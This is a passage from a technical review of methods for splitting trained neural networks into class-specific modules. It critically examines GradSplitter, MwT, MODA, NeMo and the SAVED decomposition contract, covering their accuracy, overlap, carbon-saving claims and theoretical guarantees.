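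The recurrent study has a similar gap. It describes a translator that turned the gender-neutral Estonian sentence for "she is a doctor" into "he is a doctor". Replacing the Estonian-to-English module gave 20.89 or 21.30 BLEU, depending on where the new module came from, compared with 20.80 for a network trained from scratch. A corrected pronoun would hardly change the BLEU score, so the test does not measure whether the bias is gone.

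For classification, Imtiaz and colleagues replaced modules from the least accurate network of each kind with modules from the most accurate one. The average effect ranged from a gain of 0.07 points for mathematics questions to a loss of 2.66 for parts of speech. Replacing a module with one for a different task caused a loss of 4.64 or 9.81 points, depending on the kind of network.

Qi and colleagues use GradSplitter modules to patch 90 weak networks. Each weak network recognises several classes that the strong network was not trained on, plus one target class that both recognise. For example, it might recognise nine CIFAR-100 classes and cats. The patched model runs the weak network alongside the strong network's cat module and replaces the weak network's cat score with the module's rescaled output. The modules keep 30% to 41% of the strong network's kernels.

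The F1 score used to measure the result combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of images labelled "cat" that show cats, and recall is the share of cat images that the model labels "cat". Patching raised F1 on the target class by 11.47 points on average, precision by 17.13 and recall by 4.95. Accuracy on the other classes rose by 1.85 points on average, because the patched models labelled fewer of those images as the target class.

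Most of the F1 gain comes from the half-trained networks. The 90 weak networks were split equally among three kinds. The average gain was 3.9 points for networks that were too simple, 6.0 for those that had memorised their training images, and 24.5 for those that had stopped training halfway to their best point. A developer with a half-trained network would normally finish training it. Recall also fell in seven of the twelve combinations of dataset, network design and weakness, so many patched models find fewer of the target images but also make fewer false identifications.

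In a further experiment, Qi and colleagues picked the best module for each of the ten classes from the networks trained on uneven samples and combined them. The composed models beat the best single network in all 14 cases, by an average of 5.18 points. For SimCNN on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 81.01% to 86.26%.

These modules had two advantages over the ones in the routine swaps of 2020. GradSplitter trains a head for each module while the modules compete, which may make their confidence scores more comparable. The networks were also trained on different amounts of data from each class, so there was more to gain from choosing among them. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage may disappear if the networks are trained on similar data.

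It is again unclear whether the modules were necessary, because the study doesn't compare them with using the score from the best whole network for each class, or with averaging the outputs of all ten networks. A single SimCNN trained on the full training set reaches 89.77%, so combining modules recovered much, but not all, of the accuracy lost to the uneven samples.

### The claimed carbon saving

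Pan and Rajan write that reusing and replacing modules cuts carbon emissions about 37-fold compared with training from scratch. They measured the power that the processor and memory of an iMac drew during each task and converted it with the formulas

energy in kWh = 1.58 × hours × (processor watts + memory watts) / 1000

emissions in pounds = 0.954 × energy

The factor 1.58 allows for cooling and other overheads in a data centre. The computer had no GPU available for training. Engineers normally train image networks on GPUs, which are much faster, so the ratio could be quite different in normal practice.

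Reusing modules gives a measured saving of 23.7-fold if the new network trains for the full planned period, and 18.3-fold if training is counted only up to that network's best point. Replacing modules saves 42-fold and 31.5-fold, respectively. The paper does not show how the figure of 37 was derived, but it is close to the average of the two replacement figures, 36.75. The average of all four figures is about 29.

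These ratios exclude the emissions from making the modules, which Pan and Rajan report separately as 116 pounds for a CIFAR-10 network, 371 for CIFAR-100 and 3,800 for the ImageNet subset. They acknowledge that the last figure is high but point out that the developer makes the modules only once.

The figure of 3,800 pounds is hard to believe. By the formulas above, it corresponds to almost 4,000 kWh, of which the computer itself would have used about 2,500. A desktop computer drawing 100 watts would take nearly three years to use 2,500 kWh. If the mistake is a constant factor, such as a wrong unit of time, it cancels out in the ratios, but the absolute figures are unreliable.

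A bigger problem is that the ratios depend on how often people use the classifier. They compare training a network and using it to classify a set of test images with using modules to classify the same images. Training happens once, but classifying uses energy every time, and the CIFAR-10 modules take about 2,000 times as long as the original model. If a new network uses negligible energy to classify images in comparison, a 23.7-fold saving disappears after about 24 passes through the test images. After that, the modules emit more, even without counting the emissions from making them.

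Qi and colleagues report times for GradSplitter on a modern GPU. Splitting one SimCNN trained on CIFAR-10 and one trained on SVHN takes 146 minutes, and the resulting modules can form 100 two-class classifiers. Training those classifiers from scratch takes 150 seconds each, or 250 minutes in total, so splitting saves time if a developer needs at least 59 of them. But the accuracies in the house-number tests come from choosing the best modules out of ten networks for each dataset, and splitting all 20 networks takes about 24 hours, nearly six times as long as training the 100 classifiers.

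## Training networks so that they split cleanly

The methods described so far all start from networks that were not trained to keep classes in separate parts. Three later methods, MwT, MODA and NeMo, add terms to the training loss that reward this separation. If the same kind of network splits much more cleanly after such training, then ordinary training did not produce that separation by itself. A fair comparison requires splitting and measuring both networks in the same way, which the studies seldom do.

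### Masks learned during training

In *Modularizing while Training* (MwT), Qi and colleagues attach a small fully connected layer, called a mask generator, to each convolutional layer. For each image, the generator takes the average of every incoming feature map and outputs one number per kernel, at least 0 and below 1. The network multiplies each kernel's feature map by that number, so a zero switches the kernel off. These masks change from image to image, unlike those of GradSplitter, which learns one fixed mask per class.

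The loss compares the masks of different images by cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of matching entries divided by the lengths of the two lists. For masks without negative entries, it is 0 when they have no active kernel in common and 1 when they are proportional. MwT adds two terms to the usual cross-entropy:

cohesion loss = 1 − average similarity between images of the same class

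coupling loss = average similarity between images of different classes

total loss = cross-entropy + α × cohesion loss + β × coupling loss

Cosine similarity replaces the Jaccard index, which gradient descent cannot optimise directly. The cohesion term also keeps modules small. When Qi and colleagues left it out, cohesion fell along with coupling, so images of one class used more varied kernels.

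After training, the module for a class keeps every kernel whose mask value is positive for more than 90% of the class's training images. This takes 18 seconds on average and involves no search. In the table, overlap is the Jaccard index between modules, and the last column is p/(2 − p).

| Network | Ordinary training | MwT | Kernels kept | Overlap | Overlap of random masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
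| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 92.29% | 90.86% | 17% | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| VGG16, SVHN | 95.84% | 94.74% | 14% | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 93.39% | 91.59% | 25% | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| ResNet18, SVHN | 95.84% | 95.95% | 26% | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| SimCNN and ResCNN, average of four | 92.66% | 91.53% | 15% | 0.22 | 0.08 |

The networks in the last row are the ones CNNSplitter split after ordinary training. Each of its modules kept 57% of the kernels, and MwT's modules are about a quarter of that size. Qi and colleagues also report a smaller accuracy loss, 1.13 points against 2.89, but they measured it on the trained network before splitting, while CNNSplitter's figure is for ten modules working together.

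The comparison of overlap seems to contain a mistake. Qi and colleagues give CNNSplitter's modules an average overlap of 0.58, but the CNNSplitter paper reports 0.58 as the average *difference* between modules, which would make the overlap 0.42. Qi and colleagues' own kernel counts support the lower value. CNNSplitter's SimCNN modules for CIFAR-10 each keep 62% of the kernels, and two of them merged keep about 85%, so they share about 39%. Their overlap is therefore about 0.46 (39/85), while the comparison gives 0.53.

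MwT's overlap of 0.22 is still clearly lower than CNNSplitter's 0.42. However, it is almost three times what random masks of the same size would give, whereas CNNSplitter's is close to chance. MwT's advantage therefore comes mostly from its smaller modules. The above-chance overlap may come from early layers that every class needs, but Qi and colleagues do not report overlap by layer.

The MwT paper also tracked a VGG16 during ordinary training. Its coupling stayed high throughout, and it used most of its kernels for every image. However, the paper counted a kernel as used if its feature map had even one non-zero value. A kernel that responds strongly to trucks, but to cats at only one of the 1,024 positions in an early feature map, therefore counts as shared. In the MwT network, the generator can switch off a whole map, so the measure may overstate how much more the classes share kernels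 in the ordinary network.

### Why MwT modules need retraining

Qi and colleagues build a classifier for a few classes by merging the modules, adding a new output layer with random weights, and training the result on the chosen classes for about five epochs (passes through the training images). For two classes, the merged model keeps 34% of the kernels, needs 80% less arithmetic and scores 99.25%, the same as the whole ordinary network. For five classes, it keeps 64% of the kernels and scores 95.68%, compared with 96.34% for the ordinary network.

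Ngo and colleagues tested MwT without the extra training. Classifiers made from its VGG16 modules for CIFAR-10 scored 47.9% on average, while the whole ordinary network scored 95.2% on the same classes. They take this gap as a sign that the modules are poor and that retraining would hide it.

The way Qi and colleagues cut out the modules suggests a more specific cause. They discard the mask generators after training, so the outputs of the kept kernels are no longer scaled down. If a kernel's output is 5 and its mask value was 0.2, the next layer received 1 during training but receives 5 in the module. Merging modules adds another mismatch. On a picture of a cat, the generators would have turned off kernels used only for dogs, but in a merged cat-and-dog model those kernels stay on.

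Five epochs of training could repair both problems without teaching the network anything new about cats. Keeping the generators, or fixing each kernel's mask value at its average for the class, would show how much of the drop comes from removing the generators. Ngo and colleagues did not try either. Their result shows that MwT modules do not work when first cut out, but a module's kernels could still contain the information needed to recognize its class.

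### Losses on the activations themselves

MODA, Ngo and colleagues' own method, has no mask generators. It applies similar losses directly to the outputs of each layer, and adds a third to reduce activity. If **y** is the list of a layer's outputs for one image, the losses are

affinity loss = 1 − average cos(**y**, **y**′) over pairs of images from the same class

dispersion loss = average cos(**y**, **y**′) over pairs of images from different classes

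compactness loss = average of |y₁| + |y₂| + … + |yₙ| over images

total loss = cross-entropy + 1.0 × affinity + 1.0 × dispersion + 0.3 × compactness

The cosine is the same similarity as before, and the sum in the third loss is the L1 norm. In a convolutional layer, MODA first averages each feature map into a single number. MODA includes the compactness loss because the dispersion loss can leave a unit slightly active for the wrong class. The L1 norm penalises small and large outputs at the same rate, so training keeps shrinking the output until it reaches zero.

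As an example, the table lists the outputs of a three-unit layer for two images from each of two classes, A and B, before and after some training.

| | First A | Second A | First B | Second B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.8, 0.6, 0 | 0.6, 0.8, 0 | 0, 0.6, 0.8 | 0, 0.8, 0.6 |
| After | 0.8, 0.6, 0 | 0.6, 0.8, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

Every list has length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products. Before training, the similarity is 0.96 within each class, which gives an affinity loss of 0.04. The four similarities between A and B images are 0.36, 0.48, 0.48 and 0.64, so the dispersion loss is 0.49. The outputs for each image add up to 1.4. With the weights above, the total loss is 0.04 + 0.49 + 0.42 = 0.95.

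Afterwards, the middle unit no longer fires for class B. The affinity loss is 0.02, the dispersion loss is 0 and the compactness loss is 1.2, for a weighted total of 0.38. MODA's module for a class keeps the units that fire on at least 90% of the class's training images, so the two modules, which previously shared the middle unit (an overlap of one third), now have no units in common.

This separation may be wasteful. Suppose the classes are cats and dogs, and the middle unit detects fur. One fur detector could serve both classes, but the dispersion loss penalises the network for sharing it. In *CORTEX*, Meng, Tang and Wong (2026) criticise both MwT and MODA because penalising similarity between classes can discourage useful sharing. Overlap after such training therefore depends partly on the strength of the penalty, as well as on what the classes have in common.

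### How far MODA separates the classes

Ngo and colleagues trained VGG16, ResNet18 and the smaller MobileNet on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two sets of 100 ImageNet classes, one random and one of dog breeds. Accuracy before splitting averaged 83.7%, compared with 83.9% after ordinary training. The largest loss was 2.4 percentage points, for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

They report modules as small as 2.1% of the network's weights, with as little as 1.4% of the weights shared between two modules, both for VGG16 on SVHN. Each table cell gives the average module size, followed in brackets by the approximate Jaccard overlap, calculated from the average size and the average share of weights that two modules have in common.

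| Dataset | VGG16 | ResNet18 | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 2.1% (0.50) | 9.1% (0.54) | 6.7% (0.41) |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.7% (0.35) | 8.1% (0.51) | 8.9% (0.33) |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.9% (0.40) | 22.7% (0.47) | 13.4% (0.40) |
| ImageNet, random classes | 8.8% (0.78) | 98.2% (0.98) | 84.3% (0.90) |
| ImageNet, dog breeds | 7.9% (0.88) | 99.1% (1.00) | 72.7% (0.95) |

Two modules share about half of their weights even in the case with the least overlap, MobileNet on CIFAR-10. For ResNet18 on ImageNet, the modules are almost complete copies of the network, so training did not separate the classes. Classifiers built from MODA's ImageNet modules come within one percentage point of the ordinary network's accuracy, but for ResNet18 this is little evidence that the split worked, because uncut copies of the network would also come that close.

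VGG16's ImageNet modules look small because most of the network's weights are in its fully connected layers, where MODA can drop many units. The modules still share most of what they keep.

For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, two modules share more than 99% of the weights in the first three convolutional layers and less than 0.15% in the last three. The second figure is harder to interpret because Ngo and colleagues don't give the module sizes in those layers. Two random masks that each keep 4% of a layer's weights would share only 0.16% of the layer's weights.

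### Earlier methods tested again

Ngo and colleagues also ran GradSplitter and Incite on an ordinarily trained VGG16. They built classifiers for 2 to 10 of CIFAR-10's classes and for 2 to 100 of CIFAR-100's, and did not train them further after composition. The table's sizes and shared weights are for CIFAR-10, as percentages of the whole network.

| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Module size | Shared by two modules | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
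|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole ordinary network | 95.2% | 100% | – | 78.2% |
| MODA | 94.5% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 78.2% |
| GradSplitter | 94.7% | 58.7% | 55.3% | 47.3% |
| Incite | 73.8% | 52.0% | 51.0% | 39% |
| MwT | 47.9% | 52.2% | 50.5% | 6.8% |

The first row is a control that the earlier reuse studies lacked. The ordinary network scores 92.62% on all ten classes, so Ngo and colleagues must have ignored the scores of the classes they didn't need to reach 95.2% on these tasks. None of the modular methods beats 95.2% on CIFAR-10. GradSplitter comes within half a point but loses 31 points on CIFAR-100, where each module has to reject 99 other classes.

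The size comparison with MwT and GradSplitter is less informative because both cut only convolutional kernels. In this version of VGG16, a single fully connected layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights makes up almost half of the network, and every module from these two methods has to include it. Ngo and colleagues report that MODA's modules have up to 24 times fewer weights than MwT's and up to 37 times less overlap, but for VGG16 most of that advantage comes from cutting layers that MwT does not cut. Most of the arithmetic takes place in the convolutional layers, and MODA's composed models need only 5.9% less arithmetic than MwT's on CIFAR-10 and 14.5% more on CIFAR-100.

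Incite's result is more directly relevant to ordinary networks. Its modules overlap by about 0.96, compared with an average of 0.72 in Ghanbari's own tests. This higher overlap strengthens the evidence that the classes rely on the same units.

MwT also did badly before splitting, averaging 63.0% accuracy. Much of the shortfall comes from failed training runs on MobileNet. For the random ImageNet classes, MwT's accuracy over three runs has a mean of 23.51% and a standard deviation of 38.98 points, which fits two runs at 1%, the level of guessing, and one at about 68.5%. Qi and colleagues had chosen α and β separately for each network and dataset, while Ngo and colleagues used the default settings, so tuning might have prevented some of the failures.

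Ngo and colleagues note that their splitting rule, which keeps units that fire on 90% of a class's images, works on any trained model. They don't report its results on an ordinary one, though that comparison would tell us most about ordinary training. The table compares MODA with GradSplitter and Incite, which choose units by other rules, so the methods differ in both training and splitting. Ordinary training can also yield small modules. SeaM found that 4.1% of an ordinary VGG16's weights could recognise one CIFAR-10 class, though it needed a search and a trained head for each class. After MODA's training, counting which units fire is enough to find the modules, and on the smaller datasets they work together without further changes, a result that ordinary training did not produce in any of the earlier tests.

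### Replacing a class with calibrated scores

Ngo and colleagues add a calibration layer to correct for mismatched scales when they replace a module. This small fully connected layer takes all the class scores, including the new module's, and outputs adjusted scores. They freeze both networks and train only this layer, for three to five epochs, on the weak network's training data.

The strong networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, learned five classes. Each weak network, a small LeNet5, learned the other five plus one of the strong network's classes. Half of the weak networks were overfitted by training on only a tenth of the data, and the other half were underfitted by training for only a twentieth of the usual time.

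Ngo and colleagues report that replacement raised accuracy on the target class by 12.04 points on average, compared with 0.91 for CNNSplitter's method. According to their individual results, the 12.04 average covers only the 20 replacements on CIFAR-10. The 20 on SVHN gained 3.04 points on average, so the average gain over all 40 was 7.54 points. The individual results for CNNSplitter average a gain of 0.61 points on CIFAR-10, rather than 0.91, and a loss of 0.25 points over all 40. MODA's method did better in 39 of the 40 cases.

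This is good evidence for calibration, but not for modular training. Both replacement methods used the same modules, taken from MODA's networks, so the difference in their results comes from how the scores were combined. A strong network used whole, with a calibration layer, might do just as well.

Some of the gain may not depend on the strong network. In the underfitted CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy on the classes that were not replaced rose by 6.76 points. Ngo and colleagues attribute this mainly to images that the weak network had wrongly assigned to the target class. But the calibration layer also gives an undertrained network some extra training, and they did not try calibrating the weak network's own scores without a new module.

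### From convolutional kernels to transformers

In *NeMo*, Bi, Qi and colleagues extend MwT to transformers, the networks behind most current language models. An image transformer cuts the picture into patches and passes a list of numbers for each patch through a stack of blocks. Each block contains fully connected layers and an attention step, which shares information between patches.

NeMo masks individual neurons rather than heads, the parallel parts of attention. Bi and colleagues point out that a transformer with 96 heads has fewer than ten for each of ten classes, not enough to put one in each of 12 layers. The standard test model, by contrast, has 41,472 neurons. Each patch produces a query and a key, and attention multiplies their matching entries. If a module drops an entry from the query, the same entry in the key is useless, so NeMo keeps only entries that both masks retain.

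NeMo also replaces MwT's two separate losses with one. Let s_i be the average similarity between masks within class i, and s_ij the average similarity between masks of classes i and j. Then

P = average of exp(s_i / 0.2) over classes

Q = average of exp(s_ij / 0.2) over pairs of classes

total loss = cross-entropy + α × (−log(P / (P + Q)))

If masks are equally similar within and between classes, the bracketed term is log 2, or 0.69. In the three-unit example, where similarity is 0.96 within classes and 0.49 between them, the term is 0.09. Lowering the between-class similarity to 0.2 reduces it to 0.02, so the pressure to separate classes weakens once they are fairly distinct. The exponential also concentrates this pressure on the most similar classes, because a pair with a similarity of 0.8 adds 20 times as much to Q as a pair at 0.2.

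The tests used two image transformers, ViT and DeiT.

| Model and dataset | Ordinary training | NeMo | Neurons kept | Overlap | Overlap of random masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 77.20% | 76.57% | 8% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| ViT, SVHN | 94.34% | 92.78% | 9% | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| ViT, FMNIST | 92.61% | 91.58% | 12% | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| DeiT, CIFAR-10 | 78.40% | 78.26% | 15% | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| DeiT, SVHN | 95.29% | 91.70% | 12% | 0.20 | 0.06 |
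| DeiT, FMNIST | 91.75% | 91.32% | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 |

These overlaps are among the lowest in any of the studies, and some are not far above chance. But every module keeps the first of the 12 blocks whole, and the retained fractions exclude that block. If the overlaps exclude it too, as seems likely, including it would raise the overlap for ViT on CIFAR-10 from 0.08 to about 0.43. The transformers are also weak on CIFAR-10, where an ordinary VGG16 scores 92%, so these results do not show whether a strong transformer would split as cleanly.

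An adapted version of MwT did worse than NeMo on the same models. Over the four CIFAR-10 and SVHN rows, it averaged 80.03% accuracy with 26% of the neurons, while NeMo averaged 84.83% with 11%. On convolutional networks, their accuracy was similar, at 92.41% for MwT and 92.59% for NeMo, but NeMo's modules kept 13% of the kernels instead of 18%.

Reusing NeMo's modules, like reusing MwT's, requires a new output layer and several epochs of training. Merged transformer modules for two classes averaged 96.63% accuracy with 14% of the original weights, and those for all ten classes averaged 84.38% accuracy with 52% of the weights.

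Bi and colleagues moved a module to a new task in two case studies. In the first, they trained a ViT to distinguish aeroplanes, cars and hands, then trained the hand module further to tell rock, paper and scissors apart. The module scored 72.85% with 47.6% of the neurons, while a whole network trained in the ordinary way scored 72.31%. In the second, they used CodeBERT, a transformer already trained on code in six programming languages. After three epochs of modular training, they took the Java module and trained it to detect duplicated Java code. This module scored 96.55% with 43.58% of the neurons, compared with 98.57% for the whole model, so it made about 2.4 times as many mistakes.

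Neither case shows that the module's particular content mattered. Training the Python module on the Java task, or the car module on hands, would have tested this. If those modules did equally well, the original results would show only that about half of the network is enough for a small task.

NeMo was much less successful at separating an object detector into modules. Bi and colleagues applied NeMo to part of a detector for aircraft, playgrounds, overpasses and oil tanks in aerial images. The standard precision score fell only from 46.6% to 44.9%, but the overlap between modules was 0.78. Bi and colleagues suggest that locating an object depends on context from the whole image, which the categories share.

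### What modular training costs

All three methods make training slower. In Qi and colleagues' tests, MwT took about twice as long as ordinary training (107 minutes against 53), but training and splitting with MwT took less than half as long as ordinary training followed by CNNSplitter. Ngo and colleagues measured average increases in training time of 79% for MwT and 33% for MODA, and Bi and colleagues give a range of 30% to 70% for NeMo. The extra time is easier to justify if many people will reuse parts of the network.

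Developers also have to choose how strongly to reward separation. In MODA, a higher weight on dispersion separates the classes more but lowers accuracy, while a higher weight on affinity raises accuracy but reduces dispersion. NeMo has fewer settings, but its α still ranges from 0.1 for some transformers to 1.6 for one VGG16, and setting it too high makes the network hard to train.

More classes make the task harder. When Bi and colleagues used all 1,000 ImageNet classes, training took days or weeks and performance fell, which they attribute to having fewer neurons for each class. Relaxing the coupling pressure helped only partly. NeMo would also be hard to apply to text generators, because they have no fixed classes and it would need to work out a mask for every token, the short piece of text the model produces at each step.

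None of these methods works on an ordinarily trained network without further training. The CodeBERT test suggests that a few extra epochs may be enough to make a model partly modular, but starting late probably gives a weaker result. *EMO* (2026) compares early and late starts in language models made up of 128 expert sub-networks. With only eight experts kept, a model trained for modularity from the start scored 36.1% on a general-knowledge test, while one trained for it only at the end scored 32.1%.

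## Testing modules on inputs near the decision boundary

Lee and colleagues object to judging a split by test accuracy because a composed model can match the original's accuracy and still classify many inputs differently, especially near the boundary between two classes. In April 2026 they proposed a stricter test, which compares the two models on the inputs for which the original's top two class scores are closest.

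A composed model can nearly match the original model's accuracy and still disagree with it on many images. In GradSplitter's result for SimCNN on CIFAR-10, the original model classified 89.77% of the test images correctly, and the composed model 88.90%. With these accuracies, the two models could disagree on anywhere from 0.87% to 21.33% of the images. They would disagree on 0.87% if the composed model repeated all of the original's mistakes and added a few of its own, and on 21.33% if they never misclassified the same image.

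Studies of compressed networks suggest that the true disagreement rate is often well above the minimum. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted a ResNet-50 to 8-bit numbers and found that it disagreed with the original on 4.07% of 7,854 images, although its accuracy fell by only 0.15 points. The converted network corrected 102 mistakes and made 114 new ones, and about a hundred other changes replaced one wrong answer with another. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reports a similar pattern in compressed language models. Most stayed within 1% of their original accuracy, yet 4-bit compression changed 3–8% of answers even in a 70-billion-parameter model. Neither study split a network by class, so they show only that the objection is realistic.

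### Why narrow decisions change first

The logit margin of an input is the gap between its two highest scores:

m(x) = highest score − second-highest score

Suppose a classifier gives a clear picture of a dog scores of 8.0 for dog and 1.0 for cat, and a blurred one 4.1 and 4.0. The margins are 7.0 and 0.1. If masking shifts each score by at most 0.3, it can change only the prediction for the blurred picture.

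Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, derives how many decisions a small disturbance will change:

share of changed decisions ≈ density of margins near zero × average shift in the margin / 2

The estimate divides by two because about half of the shifts widen the lead instead of narrowing it. If each 0.1 of margin near zero contains 2% of the inputs, the density is 0.2, and an average shift of 0.3 changes about 0.2 × 0.3 / 2 = 3% of decisions. The same average shift therefore changes more decisions in a task that has more inputs with margins near zero.

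Changed decisions are less concentrated near the decision boundary when conversion severely damages the model. In one converted version of DeiT-tiny, an image transformer, accuracy held and Rane found 84% of the changed decisions among the tenth of images with the smallest margins. In conversions that ruined accuracy, many confident decisions changed too. Testing low-margin inputs is still an efficient way to detect changes. One conversion of ResNet-50 changed the decisions on 51 of 200 low-margin inputs, compared with 10 of 200 inputs chosen at random.

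### The contract

The decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs where an arbitrarily small change can switch the prediction from one class to the other. If a classifier labels every number below 3 as A and every number above 3 as B, its boundary is the point 3. The boundary of a network with many classes combines all of these pairwise boundaries.

Lee and colleagues call a network decomposable if its modules meet a set of conditions that they describe as a contract:

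- Among inputs within a distance τ of the boundary, the composed model disagrees with the original on at most a fraction ε.
- The Jaccard overlap between any two modules is at most γ.
- Every module is smaller than the original by at least a fraction η.

Ten complete copies of the network would meet the first condition perfectly and fail the other two. Tiny random masks would do the reverse.

Computing the exact distance from an input to a deep network's decision boundary is infeasible. Lee and colleagues therefore select the inputs in a dataset with the smallest logit margins and count how often the two models disagree on them.

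When the composed model corrects one of the original network's mistakes, that also counts as disagreement. A composed model that improved on the original could therefore fail the contract, which measures how faithful the modules are to the original network rather than how useful they are.

### How SAVED builds the modules

The search procedure, SAVED (Semantic-Aware Verification-Driven Decomposition), has four stages:

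1. It makes one binary component per class. Each is a full copy of the network with two outputs, the score for its own class and the highest score for any other class.
2. It generates inputs near the boundary and adds them to the original data.
3. It learns a mask for each component while the trained weights stay fixed.
4. It runs the components together, predicts the class whose component gives its own class the highest score, and checks the contract.

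To make boundary inputs, SAVED alters an ordinary input in small steps until the predicted class changes. The altered input may end up well past the boundary, so SAVED then takes the midpoint between it and an input on the other side. It keeps the half whose two ends still have different predictions, and repeats. After ten rounds, the distance between the two inputs is 1/1,024 of what it was at the start.

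This bisection step comes from *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Karimi, Derr and Tang, 2019). They stop when the probabilities of the two classes differ by less than a small threshold, such as 0.0001. They start from slightly altered real images because random points near the boundary would mostly be unlike the network's training data. The procedure is harder to apply to text because two sentences can be averaged only as numbers inside the network. Lee and colleagues do not explain how they handle this.

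The masks keep or drop whole neurons or channels. SAVED trains them with the straight-through estimator, as GradSplitter does. The loss combines cross-entropy on both ordinary and boundary inputs with a reward for dropping units, and the target is usually to drop half of them. In networks such as ResNet, a clean-up step then removes the leftover weights and matches the masks across shortcuts, as in CNNSplitter.

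Lee and colleagues say this training enforces separation between modules. However, the procedure in their paper learns each mask independently, and its loss has no term for overlap. Any separation must therefore come from the classes' different training targets or from chance.

### One pass in four tests

The tests used ε = 0.1, γ = 0.5 and η = 0.3, and measured disagreement on the 20% of inputs with the smallest margins. BERT-small is a small transformer language model. DBPedia-14 sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, and AG News sorts news items into four.

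| Network and task | Disagreement | Highest overlap | Units kept | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small, DBPedia-14 | 5.21% | 0.3629 | 50% | met |
| BERT-small, AG News | 21.25% | 0.3950 | 50% | not met |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | no figure | no figure | no figure | not met |
| DeiT-small, CIFAR-10 | no figure | no figure | no figure | not met |

Lee and colleagues do not report composed accuracy for any of these networks, or how often the models disagree on the other 80% of inputs.

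The disagreement of individual DBPedia-14 modules ranges from 1.65% for the best to 50.72% for the worst, with 6.75% for a typical one. The composed model still passes the contract because it chooses the highest score across modules, so the others can make up for a bad one. An engineer who moved the worst module into a new classifier could not count on that, so passing the contract does not mean that every module is fit for reuse.

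On AG News, disagreement is between 18% and 31% for every module. These modules keep half of the units, but the contract allows up to 70%, so somewhat larger modules might have passed.

On DBPedia-14, Lee and colleagues compare their masks with two pruning methods. One, Wanda, ranks weights by their size and how active their inputs are. The other ranks units by mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activity reveals about the label. Every module in the table leaves out half of the network.

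| Method | Disagreement | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| SAVED masks, all units starting equal | 5.21% | 0.3629 |
| SAVED masks, larger weights favoured at the start | 12.72% | 0.9223 |
| Wanda, single weights | 0.97% | 0.9940 |
| Wanda, whole units | 37.95% | 0.9885 |
| Mutual information, whole units | 34.91% | 0.8668 |

When Wanda removes single weights, its modules' predictions match the original model's almost perfectly, but all 14 modules are nearly the same pruned network. Wanda therefore compresses the model without dividing it by class, which can be seen only from the overlap figure.

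It also shows that BERT-small can lose half of its weights with little effect on this task, so modules that keep half of the network are not a very demanding test. The choice of units still clearly matters, because both methods that drop whole units by other rules produce modules that differ from the original classifier on more than a third of the close decisions.

### Whether the passing modules are separate

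Two random masks that each keep half of the units have an average overlap of one third, which means that each shares 50% of its units with the other. The most similar pair of DBPedia-14 modules has an overlap of 0.3629, or about 53% of units shared. For AG News, the highest share is about 57%. By this measure, the passing modules are hardly more distinct than random masks, and there is no sign that they avoid each other's units.

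The limit of γ = 0.5 cannot detect this, because random masks meet it on average if they keep at most two thirds of the units. When each mask keeps half the network, the limit rules out nearly identical modules but does not require the classes to have parts of their own.

The low overlap may also come from the search, which can assign interchangeable units to different classes by accident when all units start equal. Favouring larger weights at the start raised the overlap from 0.36 to 0.92 in the same trained network. The second set of masks disagreed with the original more often, at 12.72%, so the two divisions are not equally good. But the large increase shows that overlap depends heavily on how the search begins.

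Repeating the search for the same class would be a useful control, as with GradSplitter. If the two resulting masks also overlapped by about 0.36, the differences between the DBPedia-14 modules would not be due to their classes. Lee and colleagues do not report such a test.

### What the theorems leave open

The first theorem bounds disagreement over the whole input space. If the models disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs near the boundary, and disagreements elsewhere make up at most a fraction δ of all inputs, then the models disagree on at most ε + δ of all inputs. This is correct, but it assumes that disagreement away from the boundary is rare. Rane's badly damaged networks show that this assumption can fail, and it remains unchecked here because there are no figures for the other 80% of inputs.

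Another theorem is meant to connect the measured disagreement with the true disagreement near the boundary. With 95% confidence, the two are supposed to differ by no more than

h = √(ln(2/0.05) / (2n))

where n is the number of inputs. For DBPedia-14, h is 0.0115, so the upper limit is 0.0521 + 0.0115 = 0.0636, safely below 0.1. As printed, the theorem sets n to the size of the whole dataset, which would make h too small. The reported values instead correspond to about 14,000 inputs for DBPedia-14 and 1,520 for AG News, a fifth of each standard test set. Lee and colleagues therefore seem to have used the right number in practice.

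The more serious problem is that h accounts only for sampling error. The measured figure is an average over inputs with small *margins*, while the theorem is about inputs at a small *distance* from the boundary, and these can be different inputs. Suppose one input has a margin of 2 in a region where the margin falls by 20 for each unit of distance, so it lies 0.1 from the boundary. Another has a margin of 1 that falls by 0.5 per unit, so it lies 2 units away. Ranking by margin wrongly places the second input closer to the boundary. Collecting more data would shrink h towards zero without correcting this.

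Ranking inputs by margin and by distance from the decision boundary gives more similar orders in some networks than in others. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, compared the two rankings in image classifiers trained to resist small malicious changes to their inputs. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the rank correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.85, which means the rankings put between about 64% and 92% of pairs of inputs in the same order. In most networks the correlation was at least 0.68.

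Those networks are a favourable case, since Ngnawé and colleagues point out that in fragile networks every input may lie close to the boundary, so distance hardly distinguishes them. Lee and colleagues do not describe training their networks against malicious changes to inputs, and they did not measure how well margin tracks distance in them. The 5.21% is a sound estimate of disagreement on low-margin inputs, but the theorem does not make it a guarantee about the region around the boundary.

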